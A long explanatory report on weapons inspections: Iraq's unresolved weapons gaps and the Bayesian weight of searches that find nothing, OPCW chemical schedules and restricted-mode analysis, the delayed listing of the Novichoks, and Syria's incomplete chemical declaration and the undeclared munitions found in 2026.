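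Iraq might have been hiding these bombs. It might also have destroyed them without recording it, or its air force might have dropped them on Iran in the 1980s and kept poor wartime records. UNSCOM's own figures suggest that bad records were a real possibility, because inspectors sometimes found more than Iraq had accounted for. By Iraq's calculation, it should have had 477 tonnes of one nerve agent ingredient left, but UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 576 tonnes. Iraq declared that 6,880 empty rockets of one type had survived the war, and inspectors counted 7,305. A government trying to hide weapons would not declare too few and then hand over the surplus. If Iraq's records were wrong by hundreds of items in this direction, some of the shortages were probably errors too.

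Inspectors and governments treated these gaps differently in early 2003. UNMOVIC listed about 100 unresolved issues in 29 groups and said it was up to Iraq to supply the missing information. It reported that its inspections had so far found no banned chemical or biological activity since 1998, but it did not conclude that there had been none. It did find that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, had flown 183 km in a test, beyond the 150 km limit, and Iraq began destroying these missiles on March 1. Blix told the Security Council in February that nobody should jump to the conclusion that the 1,000 tonnes of agent existed, though he could not rule it out.

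The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, went further, telling the Council on March 7 that three months of inspections had produced no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons program. He also said that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The agency had stronger grounds for its conclusions than UNMOVIC because by 1998 it had largely pieced together the history of Iraq's nuclear program and removed all the weapon-usable material it knew of. A new enrichment plant would also have been harder to hide than a small biological laboratory.

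The American and British governments claimed to know that Iraq had banned weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, that Iraq had, by a conservative estimate, 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. In March President George W. Bush said that the intelligence left no doubt that Iraq still had such weapons and was hiding them. France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspections to continue.

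Governments relied on intelligence reports as well as the old gaps, and they gave some of these reports to UNMOVIC. Several described biological weapons factories mounted on trucks. UNMOVIC found these reports "reasonably consistent" but had no direct access to their sources. Agreement between reports is much weaker evidence if they come from the same person, and much of this story came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. UNMOVIC also followed up reports of underground weapons plants, in some cases with ground-penetrating radar, and found nothing of special interest.

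The Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and that there were no credible signs it had resumed chemical weapons production. The group found a small number of chemical munitions from before the Gulf War, but no stockpile of the kind Powell had described. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to restart some of the programs once sanctions ended, and that he had kept his intentions ambiguous partly to deter Iran. The governments had some grounds for distrusting him, although they were wrong about the weapons.

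Scholars disagree about how much this error mattered. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides them into two schools. One thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, while the other thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, even a much more convincing inspection might not have prevented the invasion.

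### How much a failed search should count

Inspectors had searched for three and a half months and found no chemical or biological stockpile. How far this should have changed anyone's mind depends on how likely the search was to find hidden weapons if they existed. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

chance of weapons after finding nothing = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance an observer gave to hidden weapons before the search, and d is the chance that the search would have found them if they existed. If the observer starts with p at 50 percent and puts d at 60 percent, finding nothing lowers the chance of hidden weapons to 0.2/0.7, or 29 percent. But if the observer thinks Iraq is so good at concealment that d is only 10 percent, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 0.45/0.95, or 47 percent.

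More searches widen the difference. After three independent searches that find nothing, the first observer is 6 percent sure and the second is still 42 percent sure, though they started from the same belief, saw the same evidence and differ only in their opinion of the inspectors. An observer who started out 90 percent sure would still be 78 percent sure after one search that found nothing, even with the more favourable view of inspections.

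Iraq's history gave good reasons for a low estimate of d. It had hidden a biological program for four years, it tracked the inspectors' movements, and it had almost four years to prepare while they were away. But d also depends on what Iraq was thought to be hiding. Inspectors might easily miss a few boxes of documents or a flask of bacteria, but hundreds of tons of chemical agent, the munitions and staff that went with it, and working factories would be much harder to hide. UNMOVIC noted that large plants would be easy to detect, although Iraq could disguise them as civilian ones. The failed search should therefore have counted most heavily against the largest claims, which were the ones governments relied on.

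The formula also shows that finding nothing can never make hidden weapons more likely than they were before the search, however good the concealment. At worst, when d is zero, the probability stays the same. Evidence of new deception, such as a forged document or a cleaned site, can raise it.

### Whether the inspections worked

After the war many people concluded that the inspections had succeeded. UNMOVIC argued that they had largely disarmed Iraq and deterred it from starting again. Its best evidence is that while inspectors were in the country, Iraq mostly kept to limits on missile design that it had never formally accepted, such as a maximum diameter of 600 mm for liquid-fuelled missiles. Iraq exceeded the permitted range only after the inspectors left in 1998. Kamel and other senior Iraqis also told the UN that inspections had deterred them.

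However, UNMOVIC was judging its own work and its predecessor's, and the record does not fully support its case. It says that Iraq stopped its secret missile projects of 1992 and 1993 once permanent monitoring was fully working. But according to UNSCOM's closing report, Iraq dropped the J-1 missile in May 1993, six months before it accepted the monitoring plan. Monitoring also did not stop all banned work. In 1994 and 1995, with the system in place, two missile plants ordered foreign parts through a middleman, who delivered gyroscopes for long-range missiles in July 1995. Jordan intercepted another shipment that November.

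Some scholars of verification think the popular verdict overstates what inspections can do. They object in particular to the idea that inspectors had verified before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons. They are clearly right about chemical and biological weapons, since UNMOVIC said in March 2003 that it could not yet tell whether Iraq had any. The public learned from an occupying army's search, which no inspectorate could have carried out, that the weapons were gone. It is also hard to separate the effect of the inspections from that of sanctions, air strikes and the threat of invasion. UNMOVIC concedes that even limited success was not assured without international pressure.

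The inspectors deserve much of the credit for disarming Iraq. They destroyed a large part of its chemical arsenal, and Iraq destroyed much of the rest after they caught it hiding nuclear equipment in June 1991. They were much less successful at showing that Iraq had disarmed, partly because Iraq, fearing discovery, had destroyed the evidence along with the weapons. In March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that he needed months, not years, to resolve the main remaining tasks. A few more months of inspections might have settled the question for governments that trusted inspectors to find hidden weapons, but probably not for those that had already decided Iraq could hide them.

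## Why Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors look mainly for listed chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, but on routine visits to ordinary chemical plants, OPCW inspectors mainly check for chemicals on three lists. They work under much tighter rules than the UN inspectors in Iraq, who could take samples almost anywhere and have laboratories test them for whatever they suspected. The Novichoks, a group of Soviet nerve agents, were not added to the lists until November 2019, 27 years after a Russian chemist wrote about them in a Moscow newspaper.

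### The general ban and the three lists

Under the convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the lists and is legal at a waterworks, but putting it in a bomb is illegal. The ban also covers nerve agents that nobody has invented yet.

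Inspectors can't see intentions, so the negotiators also drew up lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and VX, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals and weapons ingredients with some industrial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene. States declare the plants that handle more than a set quantity, and inspectors visit a selection of them.

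Some entries name one chemical, while others describe a family of related molecules. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle, who worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, reports an estimate that the families added in 2019 include at least 300 billion possible molecules. Kelle points out that a chemist can usually tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, but many of the officials who have to apply the lists can't.

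### From a sample to a database match

An inspector testing for a listed chemical might take 250 grams of soil, a few millilitres of liquid from a pipe, or a wipe from a surface. According to an undated OPCW poster on sampling, the team then divides the sample into eight portions. It gives one to the inspected state, analyses two on site, and keeps five in case outside laboratories need them.

The inspectors dissolve the substances they want to examine out of the sample and inject the solution into an instrument with two parts. The first, a gas chromatograph, vaporises the mixture and carries it through a very thin tube, typically 30 metres long. Each substance takes a characteristic time to pass through, which the inspectors convert into a number called a retention index. The second part, a mass spectrometer, breaks each substance into charged fragments and records their masses. The resulting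 pattern, called a mass spectrum, is a rough fingerprint of the substance. The instrument can usually detect a substance at a few parts per million.

Software then compares the results with the OPCW Central Analytical Database, a subset of which inspectors carry to the site. At the end of 2024, the database held mass spectra for 4,711 chemicals and retention indices for 4,624 (OPCW, 2025). The number of chemicals with mass spectra had grown by only 64 in four years. The OPCW released a new version of the database in January 2026.

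Using both measurements makes false matches much rarer. Suppose the instrument separates 100 harmless substances in a sample and each is compared with 4,700 spectra, for a total of 470,000 comparisons. If one wrong pair in a million looks alike, about 37 percent of such samples will produce at least one false match. If the retention index must also agree, and does so by chance one time in 50, the figure falls to about 1 percent. The second check helps less than this with close chemical relatives, which can have similar spectra and similar retention indices.

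A false match could lead to an accusation against an innocent state, so the OPCW is strict about new entries. Its *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024) requires at least three members of a Validation Group, all specialists in the relevant technique, to approve each piece of data. The director-general then asks the Executive Council to approve the data the group has accepted. The council consists of 41 member governments, so governments decide which chemicals the inspectors' software can recognise.

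Approved data are then released only with the next version of the database. Data the council approved in July 2025, including some on unlisted chemicals, came out in the January 2026 version.

### What restricted mode hides

The impurities and by-products in a sample from a working plant may be enough for a rival to work out how the company makes its product. Some companies therefore require inspectors to run their instruments in a restricted mode, which shows only matches with the OPCW database. In open mode, inspectors see the other substances too and can search large general libraries of spectra.

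Inspectors also need the inspected state's agreement to use the database's entries on unlisted chemicals, according to OPCW (2026). The table shows what inspectors would learn in each mode, assuming the instrument can detect the substance.

| Substance in the sample | Restricted mode | Open mode |
|---|---|---|
| Listed chemical in the database | Match | Match |
| Listed chemical missing from the database | Nothing | Visible, perhaps identifiable |
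| Unlisted poison in the database | Match only if the state agreed | Visible, perhaps identifiable |
| New nerve agent | Nothing | Visible but unidentified |
| Company's secret ingredient | Nothing | Visible, perhaps identifiable |

In restricted mode, inspectors can't see chemicals that aren't in the database, whether they are trade secrets or new nerve agents. A clean result is good evidence that the sample contains none of the chemicals in the database, but it provides no evidence about other chemicals.

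The leader of an inspection team can recommend sending the spare portions to outside laboratories, at least two of which must then analyse them. Some of these laboratories can identify chemicals that are in no database. *Verification* (2015), a report by a group of the OPCW's scientific advisers, explains that high-resolution mass spectrometers help chemists work out an unknown substance's formula and structure. But inspectors who have seen no match on site have little reason to ask for outside analysis.

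Restricted mode is still a defensible compromise. The great majority of the plants are probably run honestly, and some inspectors come from countries where a company's competitors are based. Without restricted mode, governments might well have refused to open their civilian industry to routine inspection. But it protects a state making an unlisted weapon in a civilian plant as much as it protects an honest company.

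### Inspecting plants that make unlisted chemicals

Most industry inspections involve no chemical analysis. Between 2015 and 2024 the OPCW carried out 1,923 of them and analysed samples in 55, or just under 3 percent. It analysed no samples in 2021 or 2022, and analysed them in six inspections in 2024. On other visits, inspectors tour the plant, examine its equipment and compare its records with the state's declaration.

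However, inspectors spend a lot of time at plants that make unlisted chemicals. The figures below come from the OPCW report on 2024. The last column shows how long it would take to visit every plant once at that year's rate.

| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to visit all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
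| Unlisted chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

The plants in the bottom row make "discrete organic chemicals", a category that includes most of the carbon compounds industry produces. In 2024 they received more than two-thirds of the industry inspections and accounted for about half of the inspectors' working days at industrial sites. Even at these plants, inspectors largely look for listed chemicals, because the convention requires them to check in particular that the plants are not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

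The OPCW makes few visits, so it matters which plants it chooses. It selects them partly at random and gives more weight to some product types. In 2015 its advisers argued that the plants most relevant to the convention were flexible ones that could switch to making listed chemicals. They suggested that governments stop requiring declarations from makers of products such as soap, urea and methanol.

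The same advisers worried about plants that make small amounts of very potent drugs, such as some opioids and toxins for treating cancer. States have to declare only plants above certain tonnage thresholds, which may be far too high for chemicals this potent. The advisers asked for a review of the thresholds. Nine years later, member states were still consulting about these drugs.

Even for listed chemicals, the declarations have problems. States declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold for 2023, and 567 of them, or 70 percent, had discrepancies. Many of these may be clerical, but so many would make a real diversion hard to notice. In 2024, incorrect declarations also led inspectors to visit three plants that did not qualify for inspection.

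### How the Novichoks stayed off the lists

Britain told the OPCW in 2018 that Russia was hiding programs that dated from the 1970s. The public first learned of the new nerve agents in September 1992, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet program, and his colleague Lev Fedorov wrote about them in the newspaper *Moscow News*. Negotiators in Geneva had finished the convention's text, including its lists, earlier that month. Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov and later dropped the case.

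On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and several OPCW-designated laboratories independently confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW published a summary on April 12, less than six weeks after the attack, but did not say who had made or used the poison. That summer the same chemical killed a woman in nearby Amesbury.

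In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed listing two families of chemicals. Russia objected that the families were so broad that they might include fairly harmless substances, and proposed five groups of its own. The OPCW's director-general found that one of these did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Russia eventually dropped it. In November 2019, the member states adopted the joint proposal and the rest of the Russian one by consensus.

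How long this took depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Date | Time until listing |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet development | 1970s | 40 to 50 years |
| Public disclosure | September 1992 | 27 years |
| Convention in force | April 1997 | 22½ years |
| OPCW advisers consider the reports | April 2011 | 8½ years |
| Salisbury poisoning | March 2018 | Almost 21 months |
| Formal proposal | October 2018 | 13 months |

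The new entries took effect in June 2020. Inspectors also need reference data, and the Executive Council approved data on the newly listed chemicals in March 2021 and March 2022, three and four years after the Salisbury poisoning.

Before 2018, the official obstacle was a lack of evidence. The OPCW's advisers discussed the Novichoks in 2011, for a report to the member states' 2013 review conference, but could not verify anything about their origin or properties. Some publications, including Mirzayanov's 2008 book, gave chemical structures, but the structures contradicted one another. Kelle writes that the position was essentially the same when the director-general asked the advisers for a new review in 2018.

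Some governments probably knew more than the advisers did. German newspapers and broadcasters reported in 2018 that Germany's intelligence service had obtained a sample in the 1990s and that several allied governments had learned the formula. The usual explanation for their silence is that they feared spreading the knowledge. Listing a chemical reveals to anyone who reads the convention that it works as a weapon, and laboratories in many countries then need data on it. In 2009 the US State Department told diplomats not to start conversations about Mirzayanov's book, according to a cable that WikiLeaks later published. The instruction fits this explanation, although Washington may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Russia.

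Any proposal to list the Novichoks would also have come close to accusing Russia of hiding a program. Until 2017 Russia was destroying the world's largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons under OPCW supervision, and other governments had good reason not to disrupt that work. OPCW staff could not have proposed the listing themselves, because only a member state can propose a change to the lists.

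The fear of spreading knowledge was reasonable in the 1990s. It became less convincing once anyone could buy a book of supposed formulas, but an official listing could still have shown would-be poisoners which of the conflicting structures were right. The entries adopted in 2019 did not remove this risk, because they give specific chemicals as examples of the broad families they describe. Official OPCW documents on the new entries do not use the name Novichok, however.

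### Whether the late listing mattered

Defenders of the convention reply, correctly as a matter of law, that the general ban already covered the Novichoks. Developing, keeping or using these agents as weapons was illegal for every member from the day it joined. A few related compounds also fell under a broad family in Schedule 2. The laboratories identified the Salisbury agent long before it was listed, and in 2024 two of them found CS, an unlisted riot-control agent, in samples from the front in Ukraine.

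But these laboratories examined samples from places where an attack had already been reported. Routine inspectors have to find a weapon before anyone uses it, usually without a victim's symptoms or another government's findings to guide them. If an inspector had sampled a plant making a Novichok before 2018, restricted mode would very probably have shown nothing.

An earlier listing would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack, since a state that makes poison for assassinations is unlikely to declare the workshop. It would have been more useful in helping others prepare. In 2018 the OPCW's advisers could find no verifiable public information on how to detect these agents, protect people from them or treat victims. An earlier listing would have given more laboratories a clear reason to research these questions, and the OPCW could have started validating reference data years before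 it needed them.

The lists were soon out of date again. In August 2020, about two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related but unlisted nerve agent. The OPCW reported that the agent combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, and suggests that governments reaffirm and clarify the general ban. That would remind states of their duties, but it would not enable routine inspectors to recognise an unlisted agent.

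### What the OPCW's advisers want from forensics and AI

Two groups of advisers have recently proposed ways to look beyond the lists. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (April 2026) deals mainly with investigations after an attack. Identifying a poison doesn't show where it came from, but impurities and other traces can help reveal how someone made and stored it, which ingredients they used, and whether samples from two places are related. In 2015, advisers judged the reliability of such methods uncertain and called for more research.

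The 2026 group made 19 recommendations, including joint exercises and closer work with forensic laboratories outside the OPCW's network. It found that the network already had many of the necessary skills. A shortage of data is the harder problem for forensic work, because chemical attacks are rare and governments are reluctant to share what they know about chemical weapons. Similar secrecy delayed the listing of the Novichoks. Machine learning usually needs many examples, so the group looked at how to train models on very small datasets.

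The other group worked through 2025. Its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that AI tools could help people design toxic chemicals faster and with less expertise. It also notes that automated laboratories, which can be run remotely, might change the signs inspectors have learned to look for. But the OPCW could use similar tools to anticipate threats that are not on the lists. The group recommends exploring models that predict the toxicity, stability and spectra of chemicals related to known weapons.

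Predicted spectra could help fill gaps in the database, since nobody will ever make and measure hundreds of billions of molecules. They would be safer as leads than as proof, because a wrong prediction could produce a false accusation. The database rules already allow a calculated retention index, but only for a chemical that has just a mass spectrum in the database. The submitter must explain the method, estimate its uncertainty and apply it to at least three similar chemicals with measured values. The rules have no similar provision for calculated mass spectra. A good library of predicted weapons would be dangerous if it leaked, so governments would again have to decide how widely to share it.

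Better predictions would not overcome the limits of restricted mode either, because companies and inspected states would still control how much of the analysis inspectors could see. In principle, software could search the hidden data for suspicious chemicals and show inspectors only a warning, but companies would have to trust it not to reveal their secrets, and inspectors would have to trust its results.

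The group's most immediate proposal is to use AI to translate declarations, extract the data and store them in a searchable form, with human experts reviewing every record. Similar tools could look for inconsistencies, such as the mismatched transfers. The group also says the OPCW needs its own data scientists and software engineers to judge whether such systems work.

The OPCW has been slow to modernise its software. Its advisers complained in 2015 that its main verification system had shortcomings and that staff lacked analytical tools. At the end of 2024, the replacement for the industry part of that system was about 40 percent complete, and the OPCW had paused work on a new analytics program because it had other priorities.

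## Syria's chemical declaration, which inspectors doubted but could not disprove

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14, 2013, about three weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. OPCW inspectors soon doubted Syria's declaration, and from 2014 they repeatedly told member states that they could not confirm it was accurate and complete. In May 2026, almost a year and a half after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets that his government had never declared. Gaps in the OPCW's lists of controlled chemicals had little to do with the delay in finding them, because sarin had been on Schedule 1 from the start.

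### What the OPCW certified

The United States and Russia negotiated the deal that brought Syria into the convention, and the UN Security Council made the deal binding in Resolution 2118. Syria then declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Middle East. The OPCW now counts 26 declared sites, though some of the difference may come from how it counts them. Syria gave up 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents, according to *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026).

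Ships took the declared chemicals out of Syria in 2014, during a civil war, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. This removed most of a large arsenal. Al-Bab points out that the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, though some people on social media concluded that Syria had no chemical weapons left. The IAEA's finding on Iraq in November 1990 was also limited to what Iraq had declared.

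### Interviews, samples and amendments

In 2014 the OPCW assigned a small group of experts, the Declaration Assessment Team, to check the declaration. The team kept a list of "outstanding issues", points where Syria's account did not fit the evidence. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the monthly report for May of that year, counts 26 such issues since 2014, of which 7 were resolved. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The number of open issues had also been 19 in November 2020, according to Al-Bab (2020), so the team had opened as many issues as it closed in the five and a half years between.

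The team's interviews with Syrian officials could expose contradictory accounts of the same production run, but they were much less useful for finding out which account was true. Until December 2024, the officials answered to the government whose declaration they were explaining, and they had good reason to fear it. Syria could also influence who asked the questions. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) describes how Syria refused a visa to a member of the team and delayed the talks. According to the United Nations, the next full round took place in the autumn of 2023, after a gap of more than two and a half years.

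Samples were harder for Syria to control, but they were often ambiguous. At Barzah, a military research site in Damascus, inspectors took a sample that contained ethyl ethylphosphonate, a Schedule 2 chemical. The laboratories reported that it "could be the primary hydrolysis product" of a Schedule 1 chemical, which means it may have been left after water broke down a nerve agent. The finding justified questions, but it left room for other sources, and a trace does not show how much agent there was, when it was made, or whether any still exists. Syria promised to look into the result, but two years later the OPCW reported that it still had no sufficient explanation.

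Syria also amended its declaration repeatedly. Each amendment proved that the previous version had been incomplete, but was poor evidence that the new one was complete. A government that wants to hide as much as possible will admit only what inspectors have already found, so its amendments will look much like those of an honest government with bad records. Disagreements over a single site could last for years. The OPCW considered one site a chemical weapons production facility, but Syria denied that it had ever been one and held any records that might have settled the dispute.

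Syria had prepared its declaration within weeks, during a war, and Al-Bab allows that some omissions may have been unintentional. That explanation became harder to believe as the years passed, and in 2016 the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, sharply criticised Syria's answers.

### A proven violation and an unproven declaration

The best evidence against Syria came from chemical attacks, which the assessment team did not investigate. In April 2020 a separate OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah, in northern Syria, in March 2017. Syria's declared stock had been gone for about three years when the attacks took place, so Syria must have withheld some sarin or its ingredients in 2013 or made more later.

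Either would violate the convention, but only the first would make the 2013 declaration false. Neither indicated where inspectors should look or how much they would find. By 2020 the OPCW could therefore say with confidence that Syria had broken its promise, but not what was missing from the declaration. Inspectors could not supervise the destruction of any remaining weapons without knowing where they were.

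In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the March 2017 attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve every outstanding issue. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights and some other privileges, the first time they had done so to any member.

The OPCW had no stronger penalty. The Security Council could have gone further, but Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto. Russia's delegates also disputed that there was much to punish. In the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Council meeting that September, the Russian delegate says that the OPCW's staff had artificially dragged out the case for more than ten years to put pressure on Syria. Losing its vote in The Hague was a minor penalty for a government that had used sarin to help it survive a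 civil war, and Assad's officials evidently decided to accept it.

### What inspectors found after Assad

The new government, led by Ahmad al-Sharaa, let the inspectors in. The inspectors had information that more than 100 locations might have been involved in chemical weapons work, on top of the 26 that Assad's government had declared. Between March 2025 and May 2026 they visited more than 20 locations, took 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. They concluded that at least four of the locations could be declarable.

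Once inspectors had access, their samples became much more informative. In August 2025 they sampled decaying, buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. They went back in January 2026, took four more samples and found a second agent. Inspectors had argued with Syria for years over one trace found at Barzah, but here they had the containers and could return to them.

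The authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and another three, with more than 7,500 pages, in March. By June, Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, put the total at more than 60,000 pages, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

The new government was willing to cooperate, but inspections remained difficult. The United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria’s Chemical-Weapons Programme* quotes Lennie Phillips, a former leader of the OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria, telling the Security Council that the new government has "no institutional knowledge" of the old program. Many sites were also in ruins or full of unexploded ordnance. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders reported by the Syrian authorities, but they had disappeared. The team later saw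 pieces at a scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March the regional war forced the inspectors to leave the country, and they resumed deployments only after security improved.

In early May, a team visited several high-priority undeclared locations in central Syria and the northern coastal region. The OPCW reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with separate chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said the finds included more than 70 rockets and bombs and raw ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7, a radio station in the Emirates. The OPCW, however, said it was still analysing the chemicals.

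In June Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. This largely bears out Katoub's account of the chemicals. Because the munitions were empty, the find does not appear to have been a stockpile of weapons ready for use, but it was still serious. According to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency, some of the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

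### How far the find vindicates the inspectors

Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, argues in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that the find confirmed the 2013 declaration was "a deliberate fraud", which inspectors had long suspected but could not materially prove.

The find proves that the declaration was still incomplete after all the amendments. Deliberate concealment is by far the most likely explanation, because an army is unlikely to have forgotten weapons of types it had used in its best-known attacks. The find is weaker evidence about each of the 19 open issues, since some may still turn out to be the result of bad bookkeeping.

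Russia's delegate complained in March that the OPCW was searching for things "supposedly concealed" by Assad. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that after the discovery, Russia's delegate instead questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame. This objection has some merit, because the new authorities fought Assad, helped with the search and gain from his disgrace. But OPCW inspectors were present, and the rebels had no air force that could have used aerial bombs. The accusation that inspectors kept a baseless case open for political reasons looks much weaker than it did before May.

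The inspectors' technical judgement was therefore sound. But unexplained gaps in a declaration do not always mean hidden weapons. In Iraq, very similar gaps led governments to believe in weapons that Iraq had already destroyed. The main difference is that Syria's government kept using chemical weapons after it had supposedly given them all up. Without the sarin attacks of 2017, an outsider reading the list of open issues in 2020 would have struggled to tell whether Syria was hiding weapons or, like Iraq, had already destroyed them.

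### The state of the case in late 2026

On July 9, 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Inspectors confirmed in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed there under OPCW supervision since 2014. In November, the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told a conference of member states that a team had identified what it believed to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). A Syrian minister announced at the conference that a first chemical missile had been destroyed, according to the state news agency (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

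Inspectors have not yet visited most of the suspect locations. They saw a little over 20 in the first 14 months, and at that pace they would need roughly four more years to see the rest, although Dallafior and the Syrian government have agreed to speed up the visits. Even then, the account of Syria's weapons may remain incomplete. Katoub told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted Syria could ever produce a completely accurate declaration, partly because of Israeli air strikes. After Assad fell, Israel bombed what its foreign minister called Syria's residual chemical weapons capabilities, to keep them from "radicals". The strikes may have destroyed weapons, but they also destroyed evidence of how many there had been. Iraq created the same problem when it secretly destroyed its own weapons in 1991.

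### Whether a challenge inspection could have settled it

The convention's procedure for suspicions like these is the challenge inspection, which any member state can demand, even at an undeclared site. The accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. OPCW staff cannot start a challenge inspection themselves.

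As far as the public record shows, no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, in Syria or anywhere else. A request is a public accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can present the result as proof that it complied. The accuser has to name a place, which may expose an intelligence source, and the accused may demand access to one of the accuser's military sites in return. The longer governments go without using the procedure, the more dramatic the first request would be, so most prefer to ask questions privately.

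Governments had a further reason not to request a challenge inspection in Syria. Resolution 2118 already required the Syrian government to give inspectors immediate access to any site, and to any person they considered important. On paper this was stronger than a challenge inspection, in which the inspected state can negotiate how much the team sees, cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, and restrict sample analysis to listed chemicals and their breakdown products. Since governments could not get Syria to honour the broader right, they had little reason to expect more from a challenge inspection.

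The timetable would also have helped Syria. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and can then take up to 108 hours to let inspectors inside the site's perimeter, a total of five days. Inspectors can watch the exits once they reach the perimeter, but before that they depend largely on the state's own record of which vehicles left. Syria could have removed a few truckloads of empty bombs before the team arrived, though five days would not have been enough to hide a factory or remove every trace of nerve agent from the soil around it.

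A government would also have needed to choose the right place. By May 2026 inspectors considered about one in five of the locations they had visited possibly declarable, and they had chosen those locations with help from documents, witnesses and a friendly government. Suppose an accuser in 2018 had done equally well, with a 20 percent chance of picking a site that held something, and that Syria removed nothing. Inspections at three different sites would have had a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of finding anything. Few governments would risk three public accusations for even odds. Precise intelligence about one store would have made the odds much better, but any government that had such intelligence kept it to itself or shared it privately.

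A successful challenge inspection would have proved that the declaration was false, which the assessment team did not manage in ten years. It could not have proved that the declaration was complete, because a challenge inspection covers only one site. Under Assad, the result would probably have been inconclusive. Syria could have cited the fighting and said that it could not guarantee the inspectors' safety. That would have been hard to dismiss, because armed men had attacked an OPCW convoy there in May 2014 and briefly held some of its members. An open refusal would have helped Syria's accusers, because it would have been a clear violation that people could understand without knowing any chemistry. But Syria had already ignored a 90-day deadline, as every member of the convention knew, and the next step after a refusal was the Security Council, where Russia could block any penalty.

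## Finding, training and keeping expert inspectors

The OPCW has been checking Syria's chemical declaration since 2014, but most of its professional staff must leave after seven years. An inspector hired in 2014 would ordinarily have left by 2021, five years before the undeclared bombs and rockets turned up. Better access and instruments help much less if an inspectorate can't find or keep experts.

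### Why experts are scarce

People who have worked in a secret weapons plant are best able to recognise one, but UNMOVIC wrote that those with hands-on experience of making chemical and biological agents in bulk and putting them into weapons are "few in number and restricted to very few states". UNMOVIC and UNSCOM also had trouble recruiting fermenter experts, munitions specialists, and chemical and missile engineers. Finding interpreters who understood both the technology and the local jargon was a continuing problem.

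UNSCOM therefore relied on a small group of governments. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996) names ten countries that supplied most of its experts. Many came from national defence laboratories, and some served for as little as two weeks at a time. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, thought people who had been on several missions were particularly valuable, because the evidence at a dual-use plant usually lies in small details.

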